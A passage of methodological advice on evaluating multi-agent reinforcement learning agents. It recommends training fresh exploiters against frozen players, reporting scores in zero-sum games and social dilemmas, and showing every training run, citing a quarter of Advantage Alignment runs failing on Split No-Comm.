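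Researchers should also train a new exploiter against the frozen player, ideally from several starting points and with the same budget for every player they compare. In a zero-sum game, they should report the exploiter's winning margin. In a social dilemma, the exploiter may learn to cooperate, so the player's own score matters more. At the usual payoffs, that score should not fall below the 1 point a round that always defecting guarantees. If researchers then add the exploiter to the training pool, they should train a new one for the next test.

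All of these tests have to be repeated over several training runs. Advantage Alignment, for example, failed in a quarter of its runs on Split No-Comm. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 75% with one run, 24% with five, and about 6% with ten. The report should show the result of every run, because an average over nine reciprocators and one defector doesn't describe how any of the ten agents plays.
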